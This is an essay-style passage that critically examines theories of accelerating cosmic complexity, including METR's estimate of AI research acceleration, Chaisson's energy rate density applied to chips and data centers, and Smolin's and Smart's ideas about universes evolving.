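Researchers do not need a list of turning points to study whether AI is speeding up now. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so researchers can compare models that are too far apart in ability for any single test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version that includes unreleased models.

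The nonprofit evaluator METR used that version in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

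This evidence also has gaps: Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the rest concerns tasks with clear answers. Still, the index gives a rate of change with a stated margin of error, without anyone having to decide which models were milestones.

It also has a mechanism whose parts people can check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, describes one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Efficiency in turn depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,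 progress rises only with the square root of labor, so researchers must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though a shortage of good ideas or of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration.

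METR's estimate does not depend on a cosmic curve, and would be the same if the Cambrian explosion had happened a hundred million years later. The estimate does not confirm such a curve either. If scores on the index followed Korotayev's hyperbola toward 2029, progress in METR's later period should be about 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier one. That lies within METR's range, but so do the predictions of many other curves unrelated to the history of life. Similarly, fast progress at one AI company does not refute Korotayev's claim that the world's technological growth as a whole has been slowing since the 1970s.

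### What the coming years could test

The forecasts about AI are the easiest to check. Cotra's extrapolation will have succeeded or failed by the end of 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, examines the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

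The cosmic curves are harder to test because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Taken literally, Korotayev's equation for the Modis–Kurzweil list puts the milestones after the Internet at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An enthusiast could match the first three dates to deep learning for image recognition, the language model GPT-3, and models trained to reason step by step. Modis counts one milestone in the same years. His forecast that nothing comparable will happen until about 2050 could be properly tested if he and his critics agreed now on what would count as comparable.

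Historians could run another test now, using encyclopedias from 1900, 1950 and 2000 that cover the history of the Earth and of humanity. Someone who didn't know the purpose would draw up a list of turning points from each, under one fixed rule, and Korotayev's method would then be used to calculate a singularity date for each list. The poor geological dates of 1900 would hardly matter, since the last few entries determine the result. The habit of choosing recent events could not explain the result if all three lists gave a date in the late 2020s, but it would be the better explanation if the date moved with the year of printing.

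## Chaisson's measurements of energy flow, from galaxies to computer chips

Chaisson bases his case for a cosmic trend on energy rate density rather than a list of turning points. Scientists and engineers had already measured most of the energies and masses he uses, so anyone can repeat his calculations.

### Power divided by mass

Energy rate density is a system's power divided by its mass:

Φm = P / M

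Chaisson gives power in ergs per second and mass in grams. One watt is ten million ergs per second, so dividing a value in erg/s/g by 10,000 converts it to watts per kilogram.

The Sun radiates about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its Φm is 2 erg/s/g. An average adult eats about 2,800 kilocalories a day, or 130 watts. For a body of 65 kilograms, that is 2 watts per kilogram, or 20,000 erg/s/g. The brain uses about 20 of those watts and weighs 1,350 grams, which gives roughly 150,000 erg/s/g. The Sun is bright because it is enormous, but a brain uses some 75,000 times as much energy per gram.

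Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, lists six typical values:

| System | Age (billions of years) | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Earth's geosphere | 4 | 75 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |

He plots these values against the time when each system arose, on a vertical scale where each step up is a tenfold increase. The values rise a millionfold from the galaxy to society, most steeply near the present.

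The shape of the graph depends partly on which examples Chaisson includes. He dates plants to 3 billion years ago, which fits early photosynthesizing microbes but not land plants, which are less than half a billion years old. He uses the Sun to represent all stars, but stars ten times as massive have existed since the universe was young. Chaisson himself puts their energy rate density at 600 while they fuse hydrogen and 4,000 while they fuse oxygen. They would sit at the far left of the graph, about level with plants. He restricts the graph to systems that helped to produce life on Earth, but massive stars meet that criterion too, because they made most of the oxygen in our bodies.

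### Optimal ranges and elimination

*Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* proposes Φm as a measure of complexity "or proxy for it". Chaisson also holds that each kind of system has an optimal range of energy flow, with too little starving it and too much destroying it. Systems that stay within their range tend to survive, and the rest are eliminated. He prefers "nonrandom elimination" to "natural selection" because he applies the idea to stars and cities as well as living things.

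Stars are his best case. The Sun had a Φm of about 1 when it was new and has 2 now. It will reach about 4 in six billion years, 120 as a red giant and perhaps 2,000 shortly before the end. Over the same period, its interior changes from a nearly uniform ball of hydrogen to layers of different elements. Its remnant, a white dwarf, will be a fairly uniform ball of carbon with a Φm of about 0.002. A star of ten solar masses goes through a longer series of stages, exceeds its optimal range and explodes.

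In stars, energy flow and structure rise and fall together. Astrophysicists trace both to the same process rather than treating one as the cause of the other. Gravity squeezes the core, which heats up until heavier nuclei can fuse. This fusion raises the star's output and sorts its interior into layers.

The claim about elimination is harder to test. For stars, physicists can calculate the limits in advance, since fusion needs a certain temperature. For species, cities and societies, Chaisson infers the range from the systems that have survived, so it is no surprise that survivors fall within it. A proper test would set the range first for, say, cities of a certain size, then check whether cities outside it fail more often over the next fifty years.

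### Whose mass counts

Chaisson's values depend on which mass he divides by, and his choices vary. His 2014 review lowers the Milky Way's value from about 0.3 to 0.1 by including dark matter, the unseen material that holds the galaxy together. The choice of mass matters far more for the Earth. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight (a terawatt is a trillion watts), so a value of 75 implies a mass of about 1.6 × 10²² grams, roughly that of the atmosphere plus the top few tens of meters of the ocean. Dividing by the mass of the whole planet instead gives 0.0002, far below the Milky Way's value.

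Leaving out the Earth's interior is defensible, since sunlight doesn't pass through it. But the same principle, counting the mass that energy flows through, undermines the figure for human society, the highest in the table. Chaisson divides the 19 terawatts that civilization uses by the mass of its 7.3 billion people, at about 50 kilograms each, and explicitly leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles.

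The result is very different if they are included. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that everything people have made and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, most of it concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. About 40 billion tonnes of that is metal.

| Mass counted | Grams | Φm of society (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | about 500,000 |
| Metal in use | 4 × 10¹⁶ | about 5,000 |
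| Everything people have made | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | about 170 |

With everything included, society falls below plants. Even if only metal counts, as a rough stand-in for machinery, society falls below animals.

Chaisson defends leaving out the mass of machinery by saying that people are the building blocks of society and that he treats other systems the same way. He leaves out clothes when he evaluates a person, the body when he evaluates the brain, and the soil and tunnels when he evaluates an ant colony. The defense is flawed because the brain's 20 watts pass through the brain, while only about 130 of the 2,600 watts that civilization uses per person pass through the person. The rest pass through furnaces, engines and wires, whose mass he doesn't count. If he counted only the energy that flows through people, society would have the same value as a human body, about 20,000.

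The 2013 *Future Evolution* supplement to his website uses the same method to estimate about 700,000 ergs per second per gram for city dwellers. Chaisson's figure for astronauts on the International Space Station is about 10 million. The station as a whole generates roughly 100 kilowatts and weighs about 420 tonnes, so its figure is about 2,400, which is lower than a lizard's.

The choice of mass affects the trend as well as the ranking. Energy use per person has risen steeply since 1900, and so has Chaisson's value for society. But total world energy use has grown about thirteenfold since then, from about 1.4 terawatts, while the mass of human-made things has grown about thirtyfold, from about 35 billion tonnes. If society's mass includes things like buildings and roads, its Φm has fallen from about 400 in 1900 to less than half that today.

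### Engines at full power and animals at rest

Chaisson finds a steady rise among machines too. Nikolaus Otto's 1878 engine had an energy rate density of about 40,000 erg/s/g, and Gottlieb Daimler's 1899 engine had 220,000. The figure was a million for the Wright brothers' 1903 engine and ten million for the gas turbines of the Second World War, and it rose from 26 million to 82 million over five generations of American jet fighters. This trend is real, because engineers did make engines lighter for their power, which aircraft required.

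Comparing these machines with animals is harder because Chaisson measures them differently. He prefers the resting rate for animals and warns that mixing resting and active rates "creates unfair comparisons", but he mostly uses peak output for machines. American cars of 2004 had 5.5 horsepower per hundred pounds, which converts to 910,000 erg/s/g, but that is the engine's maximum output. A human athlete at full effort reaches about 500,000 by his figures, and a cheetah briefly reaches a million.

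Chaisson supports the figure for cars with a second calculation, in which a typical car burns a million kilocalories of gasoline a day, or about 120 liters, which is more than most cars' tanks hold. A car driven 50 kilometers a day burns four or five liters. Averaged over 24 hours, as the human figure is, this gives about 11,000 erg/s/g, or half the value for a person. A car's energy rate density is far higher than a person's only while the car is accelerating hard.

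Chaisson accepts the ranking his method produces. Some big historians object that machines are artificial and don't belong on the same scale as living things. He replies that people are part of nature, so what they build is too. He suggests that a jet aircraft may be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal, and asks why vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers should be less complex than we are.

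### Computers from ENIAC to the laptop

*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* applies the same method to computers. Chaisson chose machines he had used himself, except for the oldest and the newest.

| Computer | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 64,000 |
| UNIVAC, 1950s | 95,000 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 320,000 |
| Desktop, 1990 | 200,000 |
| MacBook laptop, 2010s | 280,000 |
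| Titan supercomputer, 2010s | at least 500,000 |

These values are for whole machines, including the case. They overlap with the values for brains and society, though Chaisson stresses that Φm measures complexity, not intelligence.

He also suggests that the rise in Φm parallels Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and may be the reason for it. His own numbers hardly support this. The Intel 8080 chip of the 1970s had 6,000 transistors. The Itanium 2, which he describes as the state of the art, had nearly 100 times the 7.5 million in a Pentium II, or about 100,000 times as many as the 8080. Yet Φm fell slightly from the Cray-1 to the laptop, so it barely reflects how much more capable computers became over those decades.

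Chaisson's expectation of a further leap beyond humans rests on the same graph. In his chapter on singularities, he treats it as inevitable that something newer will outrank us in complexity. He thinks humans may merge with machines, give way to them or live alongside them. But if jet engines already rank above us on this scale, a higher rank has little to do with better thinking.

### The energy rate density of an AI accelerator

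An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the huge numbers of multiplications that AI models need. Nvidia's B200, a widely used one, draws about 1,000 watts. It consists of two pieces of silicon, each about 800 square millimeters in area. At the usual wafer thickness of about three quarters of a millimeter, they weigh roughly 2.9 grams together:

Φm = 10¹⁰ erg/s / 2.9 g ≈ 3.4 × 10⁹ erg/s/g

This is a little too high, since some of the power goes to memory chips mounted beside the silicon. The silicon also needs other hardware to run. Nvidia sells eight of these accelerators in a server, the DGX B200, which draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and weighs 142 kilograms, including its fans, power supplies and steel case.

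The server in turn needs a building with cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators. Operators rarely publish how much their data centers weigh, so the last row of the table is a rough estimate. It assumes a site that draws 100 megawatts, with 50,000 square meters of floor space and two tonnes of structure and equipment per square meter.

| What one weighs | Power | Mass | Φm (erg/s/g) | Compared with a brain |
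|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon | 1 kW | 2.9 g | 3.4 billion | 23,000 times |
| Server | 14.3 kW | 142 kg | 1 million | 7 times |
| Data center | 100 MW | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 | one fifteenth |

The result changes by five and a half orders of magnitude, almost as much as the difference between the Milky Way and human society in Chaisson's table. The estimate for the building could be three times too high or too low without making much difference to this comparison.

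Smart has stated that a chip's energy rate density is about ten million times the brain's. For the bare silicon of a B200, the ratio is about 23,000. To reach ten million, one would have to count only the top two micrometers of the silicon, roughly the part that holds the transistors and the first wires, and treat the rest as support. There is a case for this, since the calculations happen there, but one would then also have to leave out the brain's water, fat and blood vessels.

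A fair comparison of a brain and a chip includes the systems each needs to work. A brain needs a heart, lungs and a gut, and a chip needs power supplies and cooling. With its support system, the brain has the energy rate density of a human body, 20,000. The chip with its support system has that of a data center, about 10,000. Given how rough the data center figure is, the two are about equal.

None of these figures depends on what the chip is computing, provided it is working at full power. An accelerator multiplying random numbers has the same Φm as one running the best AI model, and two models of very different ability can run on the same server at the same power. Φm therefore does not measure progress in AI, much of which comes from better software and training.

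### Whether an efficient chip is a simpler one

If engineers redesign a chip to do the same calculations at half the power and the same weight, its Φm halves. By Chaisson's measure it has become less complex, although the new design may well be more intricate. Solis (2023) makes a general version of this objection in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*. Chaisson's theory concerns free energy, the energy that can do useful work, but Solis finds that many of Chaisson's figures are for total energy, including waste, which makes a wasteful system look more complex than an efficient one.

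Counting only the useful energy would help with an engine, whose useful output is a definite amount of work, but not much with a chip. A chip turns practically all its electricity into heat, and its useful product is a calculation, which is not an amount of energy.

Chaisson answers that each transistor uses less energy than its predecessor, but engineers pack more of them into less mass, so energy per gram has tended to rise. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* makes a similar point about fuel-efficient cars, which people tend to drive more. This may describe the computer industry's behavior well, but it makes a high Φm the result of commercial decisions about how to use each gain in efficiency. By this measure, a company that chose longer battery life over speed would be making simpler phones. Smart's idea of STEM compression, by contrast, treats falling energy per computation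 as a sign of progress.

### Simple things with high values

One can test Φm by looking for simple objects with high values, and they are easy to find. A two-kilowatt electric kettle that weighs two kilograms with its water comes to 10 million erg/s/g, the same as Chaisson's round figure for a modern jet aircraft. The filament of an old 60-watt light bulb, a coil of tungsten wire weighing about 0.02 grams, comes to 30 billion erg/s/g, about nine times the value for the bare silicon of the B200.

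Some intricate things also score low. A dormant seed has almost no energy flow, and a switched-off laptop has none. Chaisson concedes the point about the computer. He says that complexity has two parts, structure and function, which probably multiply, and that nobody can yet separate them. On this view, Φm measures a mixture of a thing's structure and its current activity. That would explain why a bear's Φm falls by orders of magnitude when it hibernates, though it keeps all its organs.

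Among animals, small bodies use more energy per gram, so a mouse at 40,000 ranks above a human being at 20,000. Fish and amphibians rank slightly above reptiles, which appeared later, insects rank above all three, and birds rank highest. Chaisson argues that birds deserve their position because flying in three dimensions is a complex skill, which is reasonable, but he has no similar argument for mice. He acknowledges that Φm doesn't correlate strongly with evolution for individual kinds of animals, and claims a strong correlation only for broad groups.

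His general reply is that exceptions are normal, because nature varies and few systems lie exactly on any curve. He adds that no useful investigation could begin if it first had to explain every outlier. This is reasonable but incomplete. Doctors are right that smoking causes lung cancer even though some smokers never get it, but they can diagnose the cancer without knowing whether the patient smokes. Similarly, deciding whether the kettle is an outlier or a refutation requires a way of judging complexity that doesn't use Φm.

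### Circularity and cause

This is Solis's main objection. A researcher who introduces a new medical test has to compare it with existing ones, and can't show that it detects every heart attack by defining a heart attack as a positive result on the new test. Chaisson doesn't compare Φm with other measures of complexity, though the physicist Seth Lloyd has collected more than forty. Lloyd told Solis that he had not come across Φm.

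Chaisson replies that alternatives such as information and entropy are worse, whereas every physicist knows what a watt and a gram are. He is right that Φm is easier to measure, but being easy to measure doesn't make a quantity a measure of complexity. Temperature, for example, is also easy to measure precisely.

Chaisson's view of galaxies illustrates this circularity. He once described the Milky Way as an ecosystem as complex as a tide pool or a tropical forest. He now considers that a subjective impression, and thinks galaxies are simpler than almost any living thing and probably simpler than most stars, in keeping with their low Φm. He rejected gene counts when they ranked an apple above a person, but when Φm ranked a galaxy below a leaf, he kept the measure and changed his mind about galaxies. Either response can be sensible, but his method provides no rule for choosing between them.

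Solis also argues that cars, aircraft and chips aren't complex systems. He lists seven features that specialists commonly mention, including unpredictable behavior, self-organization and the ability to adapt, and proposes his own cutoff, that a complex system should have at least five. A car has only one, many interacting parts. The argument applies less well to AI. Engineers expect a jet to behave predictably, but developers regularly find abilities and faults in AI models that nobody designed. By Solis's criteria, a trained model might count as complex even though the chip it runs on does not.

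In a largely friendly review of *Cosmic Evolution* in American Scientist (2001), the reviewer praised Chaisson for defining complexity and then using the definition, which many writers on the subject don't do. But the reviewer found no clear reason why structures with a high energy flow should be especially complex. The connection might be only something we observe. The reviewer also pointed out that, as Chaisson acknowledges, order increases with Φm only up to a point and then decreases, because a strong enough flow tears a system apart. So we can't tell from the values alone that a brain is more complex than the Sun, because the Sun might be on the rising side of the curve and the brain on the falling side.

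Chaisson answers this with optimal ranges. A brain at 150,000 is within the range for brains, while a star at that level would blow itself apart. But this means that a value of Φm can't be interpreted without knowing what kind of system it belongs to, even though the reason for having a single measure was to compare different kinds.

Chaisson is inconsistent about whether energy flow causes complexity. He writes at one point that "energy is the cause, complexity is the effect", and at another that energy flow is probably only partly responsible. The cautious version is much easier to defend, since stars, plants and cities can't keep their order without a supply of energy. But six points on a graph can't show whether more energy per gram brings about more complexity. Evidence could come from comparing closely related systems that differ in energy supply, such as animal lineages before and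 after they moved to richer food. Chaisson cites one result of this kind, that among about 550 species of mammals, those with higher metabolic rates tend to have larger brains for their size. This is better evidence than the master graph, but it is still a correlation, and it concerns brain size rather than complexity in general.

### Functional information as a rival measure

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a different approach in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. They use functional information, a quantity that the biologist Jack Szostak had introduced twenty years earlier. It measures how rare it is for a random arrangement of a system's parts to do a particular job:

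I = −log₂ F

F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do the job at least as well as the one in question. If one arrangement in 1,024 does, the functional information is 10 bits. If one in a million does, it is about 20 bits.

Biologists have measured it for short molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. They make an enormous number of random sequences, select those that bind to a chosen target, and work out how rare those are. In one set of experiments, molecules that bound ten times as tightly were roughly a thousand times rarer, a difference of about ten bits.

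Wong, Hazen and colleagues then propose, as a law of nature, that the functional information of a system will increase if many of its possible configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply this to minerals and stars as well as to life, and count lasting a long time as a function. In one of their examples, the dust that formed the solar system contained at most a few dozen kinds of mineral, and Earth has about 6,000 today.

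The proposal received much attention, and other researchers have taken up the idea that selection operates beyond biology. In a letter to the same journal in 2024, Meredith Root-Bernstein objected that evolution is not driven toward greater information and complexity. Others have complained that the law can't be tested, because nobody can calculate functional information for anything as complicated as a cell. That would require knowing how many of all the possible arrangements of its molecules would work. For living things, the law also comes close to being true by definition, since selecting for a function almost inevitably favors the arrangements that perform it well. Applying the law to minerals is a bolder claim, and critics doubt that lasting a long time is a function in the same sense as digesting food.

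Functional information avoids several of the difficulties with Φm. The kettle and the filament score low because many arrangements of metal will get hot when a current passes through them. A seed keeps its score while dormant. A chip that does the same work on half the power scores higher if saving power is part of the job. The measure also applies to software. A trained AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and almost all random settings of those numbers would produce gibberish, so a model that can write a working program has very high functional information for that task.

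The weakness of this measure is that it can't be calculated until someone specifies a task. A brain has one score for recognizing faces and another for regulating breathing, and there is no agreed way to combine them. A galaxy, a leaf and an AI model also have no task in common except continuing to exist.

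## Smart's analogy between the universe and a developing organism

Smart compares the universe to a growing organism, with machine intelligence as one of the predictable stages. He calls this an evolutionary development, or evo devo, universe. His argument relies on this comparison and doesn't require a measure of complexity.

### From twins to universes

Smart gives the fullest version of the analogy in his chapter of *Evolution, Development and Complexity* (2019), edited by Georgiev, Smart and colleagues. It starts from the observation that most molecular events in an embryo are random, yet the embryo almost always becomes a recognizable member of its species. Smart attributes this to a small set of genes, including the Hox genes, which determine an animal's body plan. A change to one of these genes usually stops development or causes serious defects, while a change to most other genes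 produces a slightly different animal. His standard example is identical twins, who pass the same developmental milestones because they share these genes.

Smart then compares genes to the constants of physics, such as the strength of gravity and the masses of particles, which physicists can measure but can't derive from theory. He says most of these constants could be different and the universe would still work, while a few need almost exactly their actual values for stars, chemistry and life to exist. Physicists call this fine-tuning. In Smart's analogy, the finely tuned constants are the genes that steer development, and two universes with the same constants are twins. They would contain different galaxies and species, but both would produce life, then intelligence, then intelligent machines.

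This conclusion could be true of universes without being true of planets. Suppose each twin universe has 10²² planets and intelligence arises on one planet in a trillion. Each universe would then have about ten billion intelligent species, although intelligence would be extremely rare on any given planet. Smart accepts something like this, since he allows that it may take a whole galaxy of stars to produce one intelligent civilization. But he also expects computing power to grow in much the same way on all Earth-like planets with tool-using intelligence, which is a stronger claim that the large number of planets can't support.

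### Where the 95 and the 5 come from

Smart quantifies the analogy with what he calls the 95/5 rule. In his chapter for Dick and Lupisella, he "tentatively" proposed that about 95 percent of the creation and control of any complex system is local and unpredictable, while about 5 percent is developmental and works from the top down. One of his examples was the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, in which perhaps 2 to 3 percent of some 13,000 genes, or 260 to 390, belong to the developmental toolkit.

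By 2019 his main evidence was that about 5 percent of the DNA in humans, mice and rats is highly conserved, meaning it has changed very little since their common ancestor. He also cited a finding that fewer than 10 percent of animal genes are substantially regulated during processes such as the formation of organs. The first figure is a share of DNA letters and the second a share of genes, and neither measures how much control those letters or genes have. Conserved DNA also includes genes for routine tasks such as building proteins, which every cell needs, whether in an embryo or not.

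The 5 percent figure doesn't hold even for all living things. Adam Siepel and colleagues estimated in *Genome Research* in 2005 that 3 to 8 percent of the human genome is conserved, compared with 37 to 53 percent of the fruit fly genome and 47 to 68 percent of the baker's yeast genome. Flies develop just as reliably as people do. The human percentage is low mainly because our genome contains a lot of DNA with no known function.

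The 95/5 rule fits the constants of physics no better. Smart counts about 26 of them, and 5 percent of 26 is 1.3. But his list of finely tuned quantities includes the cosmological constant, the gravitational constant, Planck's constant, the difference in mass between neutrons and protons, and the strengths of three other forces. Some of these may depend on one another or fall outside the 26, but even four out of 26 would be 15 percent. Smart originally called 95/5 a rule of thumb, and it is best read as a claim that the predictable part of a system is usually the smaller part.

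### Why the analogy needs ancestors

Embryos develop reliably because those that went badly wrong left no descendants, so over millions of generations natural selection favored genes that kept development on course despite accidents. The analogy gives no reason to expect a universe to develop reliably unless universes also inherit something from ancestors and some kinds leave more descendants than others. We observe only one universe, and it may have no ancestors.

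Two universes with the same constants would have much in common. For example, they would form similar stars, because gravity and nuclear fusion would work identically in both. Ordinary physics explains this similarity, just as it explains why two pots of water boil at the same temperature. The similarity doesn't imply that anything guides either universe toward intelligence.

Smart recognizes the gap and usually states his conclusion conditionally. In *Humanity Rising* (2015), he argues that the universe must show both evolution and development if it goes through a cycle of birth, reproduction and death. His 2021 essay includes a similar condition. To fill the gap, he turns to cosmological natural selection, a hypothesis the physicist Lee Smolin published in 1992.

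The physicists John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt had suggested that matter crushed at the center of a black hole might expand again as a new universe with different physics. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Smolin built on this idea by supposing that the new universe inherits its parent's physics with small changes. Universes that make more black holes would then have more offspring, and the offspring would tend to make many black holes too.

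The effect builds up quickly. If one universe makes 10 black holes and another makes 100, and their descendants do the same, the fifth generation will have 100,000 universes descended from the first and ten billion from the second. A universe picked at random from that generation would almost certainly come from the second family. Smolin therefore expects our constants to be close to the best values for making black holes, so that a small change in any of them would usually reduce the number.

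This would explain some of the fine-tuning that life depends on. Most black holes come from massive stars, and carbon and oxygen help gas clouds cool and collapse into such stars. A universe that makes many black holes therefore also has the ingredients of life. But life itself is a side effect in Smolin's theory, which explains why stars form reliably but not why intelligence would.

Nobody has seen a black hole produce a universe, and no established theory describes how the new universe would inherit its physical constants. For selection to work, those constants would have to be close to the parent universe's but not always identical. If they came out at random, as Wheeler suggested they might, there would be nothing for selection to preserve.

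### The neutron star test

Smolin's theory has an advantage over many other ideas about multiple universes because he identified an observation that could refute it. A neutron star is the collapsed core of a massive star, with more matter than the Sun in a ball about 20 kilometers across. Above a certain mass, it can't support its own weight and becomes a black hole, so a lower limit means more black holes.

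The physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown had proposed that particles called kaons collect inside neutron stars and make them easier to compress, which lowers their maximum mass to about 1.5 times that of the Sun. This happens only if the strange quark, one of the kaon's components, is light enough. The strange quark's mass has little effect on chemistry or on how stars form, so selection for black holes should have favored a light one. A heavy enough neutron star would show that the quark is too heavy for this to happen, and that a universe with a lighter one would have more black holes than ours.

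Smolin gave different values for "sufficiently heavy" over the years. In 1997, in *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories*, he wrote that a mass above 2.5 Suns would refute the theory. In 2004, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, he still considered 2.5 certainly enough, but wrote that anything above 1.5 would be "troubling" for someone who fully trusted Bethe and Brown's limit. In 2006, in *The status of cosmological natural selection*, he gave the predicted maximum as about 1.6 and reported that all the well-measured neutron stars were between 1.3 and 1.45. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, wrote that a star of about 2 solar masses or more would cast serious doubt on Smolin's hypothesis or falsify it.

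Astronomers have since found several heavier neutron stars. They are pulsars, which send out regular radio pulses, and astronomers can weigh them precisely when they orbit another star.

| Pulsar | First estimate (solar masses) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| J1614−2230 | 1.97 ± 0.04 (2010) | 1.91 ± 0.02 (2018) |
| J0348+0432 | 2.01 ± 0.04 (2013) | 1.81 ± 0.04 (2024) |
| J0740+6620 | 2.14 ± 0.10 (2019) | 2.08 ± 0.07 (2021) |

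A fourth, J0952−0607, may be heavier still. In 2022 astronomers estimated it at 2.35 ± 0.17 solar masses, though the estimate depends on a model of how the pulsar heats its companion star.

In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin judged that the first of these, at 1.97, was just inside the range that kaon cores allow, and said that his theory remained highly vulnerable. But 1.97 is well above the limit of 1.6 he gave in 2006, and J0740+6620 exceeds 1.6 by nearly seven times its margin of error, so that prediction has failed. The limit of 2.5 he gave in 1997 has held so far, which leaves the theory weakened but not refuted. Calculations of how matter behaves at such densities are still uncertain, so the limit could change.

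Some physicists doubt that the test was ever sharp. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) calls the limit "blurry", because lowering the maximum mass of neutron stars would arguably add only a few black holes to a population ranging from about one to a hundred solar masses. But the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas wrote in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* (2002) that the number of black holes could differ by at least a factor of ten. Even a small advantage would matter if there had been many generations. A universe with 1 percent more offspring than its rivals would have about 21,000 times as many descendants after a thousand generations.

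Smolin's other two predictions are harder to check. One is that inflation, a supposed burst of expansion in the early universe, depends on a single adjustable parameter. The other is that few massive stars formed before there was carbon to help gas cool, which is also uncertain according to the 2024 paper.

The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin made a different objection in 2006, before the heavy pulsars were known. He argued that black holes can appear through random quantum fluctuations in nearly empty space. If the universe expands forever, these will eventually far outnumber the black holes formed from stars. A larger cosmological constant, which makes space expand faster, would produce more of them, so our universe's constant can't have the best value for making black holes. Smolin replied that Vilenkin was relying on theories of gravity at scales where nobody has tested them. The reply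 is fair, but Smolin's own account of what happens inside black holes has the same weakness.

### Universes that reproduce through intelligence

Smart thinks Smolin's theory is a promising start with two faults. It predicts that universes will make as many black holes as possible, whereas animals and plants balance the number of their offspring against other needs, such as growing a body. It also gives intelligence no role, although intelligence affects reproduction in many living things. Smart calls his alternative cosmological natural selection with intelligence.

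Correcting the first fault removes the test, because the neutron star prediction follows only if selection maximizes the number of black holes. If universes trade some black holes for greater complexity, a neutron star of any mass is consistent with the theory. Smart says that critics were wrong to think a shortfall in black holes would invalidate the theory. That is correct for his version, but it is also a reason to have less confidence in it, since he offers no equally definite test to replace the neutron star prediction.

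The evolutionary psychologist Michael Price, in another chapter of the volume by Georgiev and colleagues, argues for intelligence more directly. In biology, the more improbably complex a trait is, the more likely it is that natural selection shaped it for some function. An eye, for example, is more clearly an adaptation than skin color is. Price applies this principle to the universe, arguing that life is the most improbably complex thing we know of and so is more likely than black holes to be the universe's means of reproduction. He expects our descendants, in whatever form, to learn to make new universes, probably with something like artificial black holes.

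But a complex thing inside an organism needn't be one of that organism's adaptations. A tapeworm is far more intricate than a dog's coat, yet it doesn't help the dog reproduce. It is complex because tapeworms have their own history of natural selection. Life on Earth also has its own history of natural selection, which explains its complexity without any selection among universes.

Price's argument also has a problem with timing. He agrees that past selection produces adaptations, so eyes exist because they helped earlier animals survive. If intelligence is an adaptation for making universes, intelligent beings in earlier universes must have made some. Yet Price says his theory doesn't imply that intelligence helped make universes in the past. If it didn't, intelligence might still make universes in the future, but that wouldn't explain why it exists now.

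In Smart's own proposal, intelligence can do less. He compares the beings at the end of a universe to plant breeders, who can influence the next generation without designing it. They might adjust a few constants to make the next universe friendlier to life, if constants can pass through a black hole at all. Selection could then favor universes that produce intelligence, which would provide the missing reason to expect intelligence. But this explanation requires the extra assumption that beings in earlier universes succeeded in adjusting the constants, and there is no evidence that they did.

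### Replaying the history of life

Evidence from Earth can test part of the argument without any theory about other universes. If intelligence is a developmental milestone, evolution should tend to produce it repeatedly. Stephen Jay Gould, however, compared the history of life to a random walk. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to an early point and replaying it. He expected chance events to send evolution down a different path each time, almost never leading to anything like humans.

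His fellow paleontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Octopuses and humans both have camera-like eyes, though their common ancestor did not. Placental and marsupial mammals evolved similar forms on different continents. Smart also cites research suggesting that nervous systems may have evolved three separate times. He thinks some biologists and most astrobiologists have moved toward Conway Morris's view, although the debate continues.

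The examples are real, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Octopuses and humans inherited light-sensitive cells and some of the same controlling genes from their common ancestor, so their eyes didn't evolve fully independently. Life on another planet would lack this shared inheritance. A list of convergences also leaves out traits that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk and human language.

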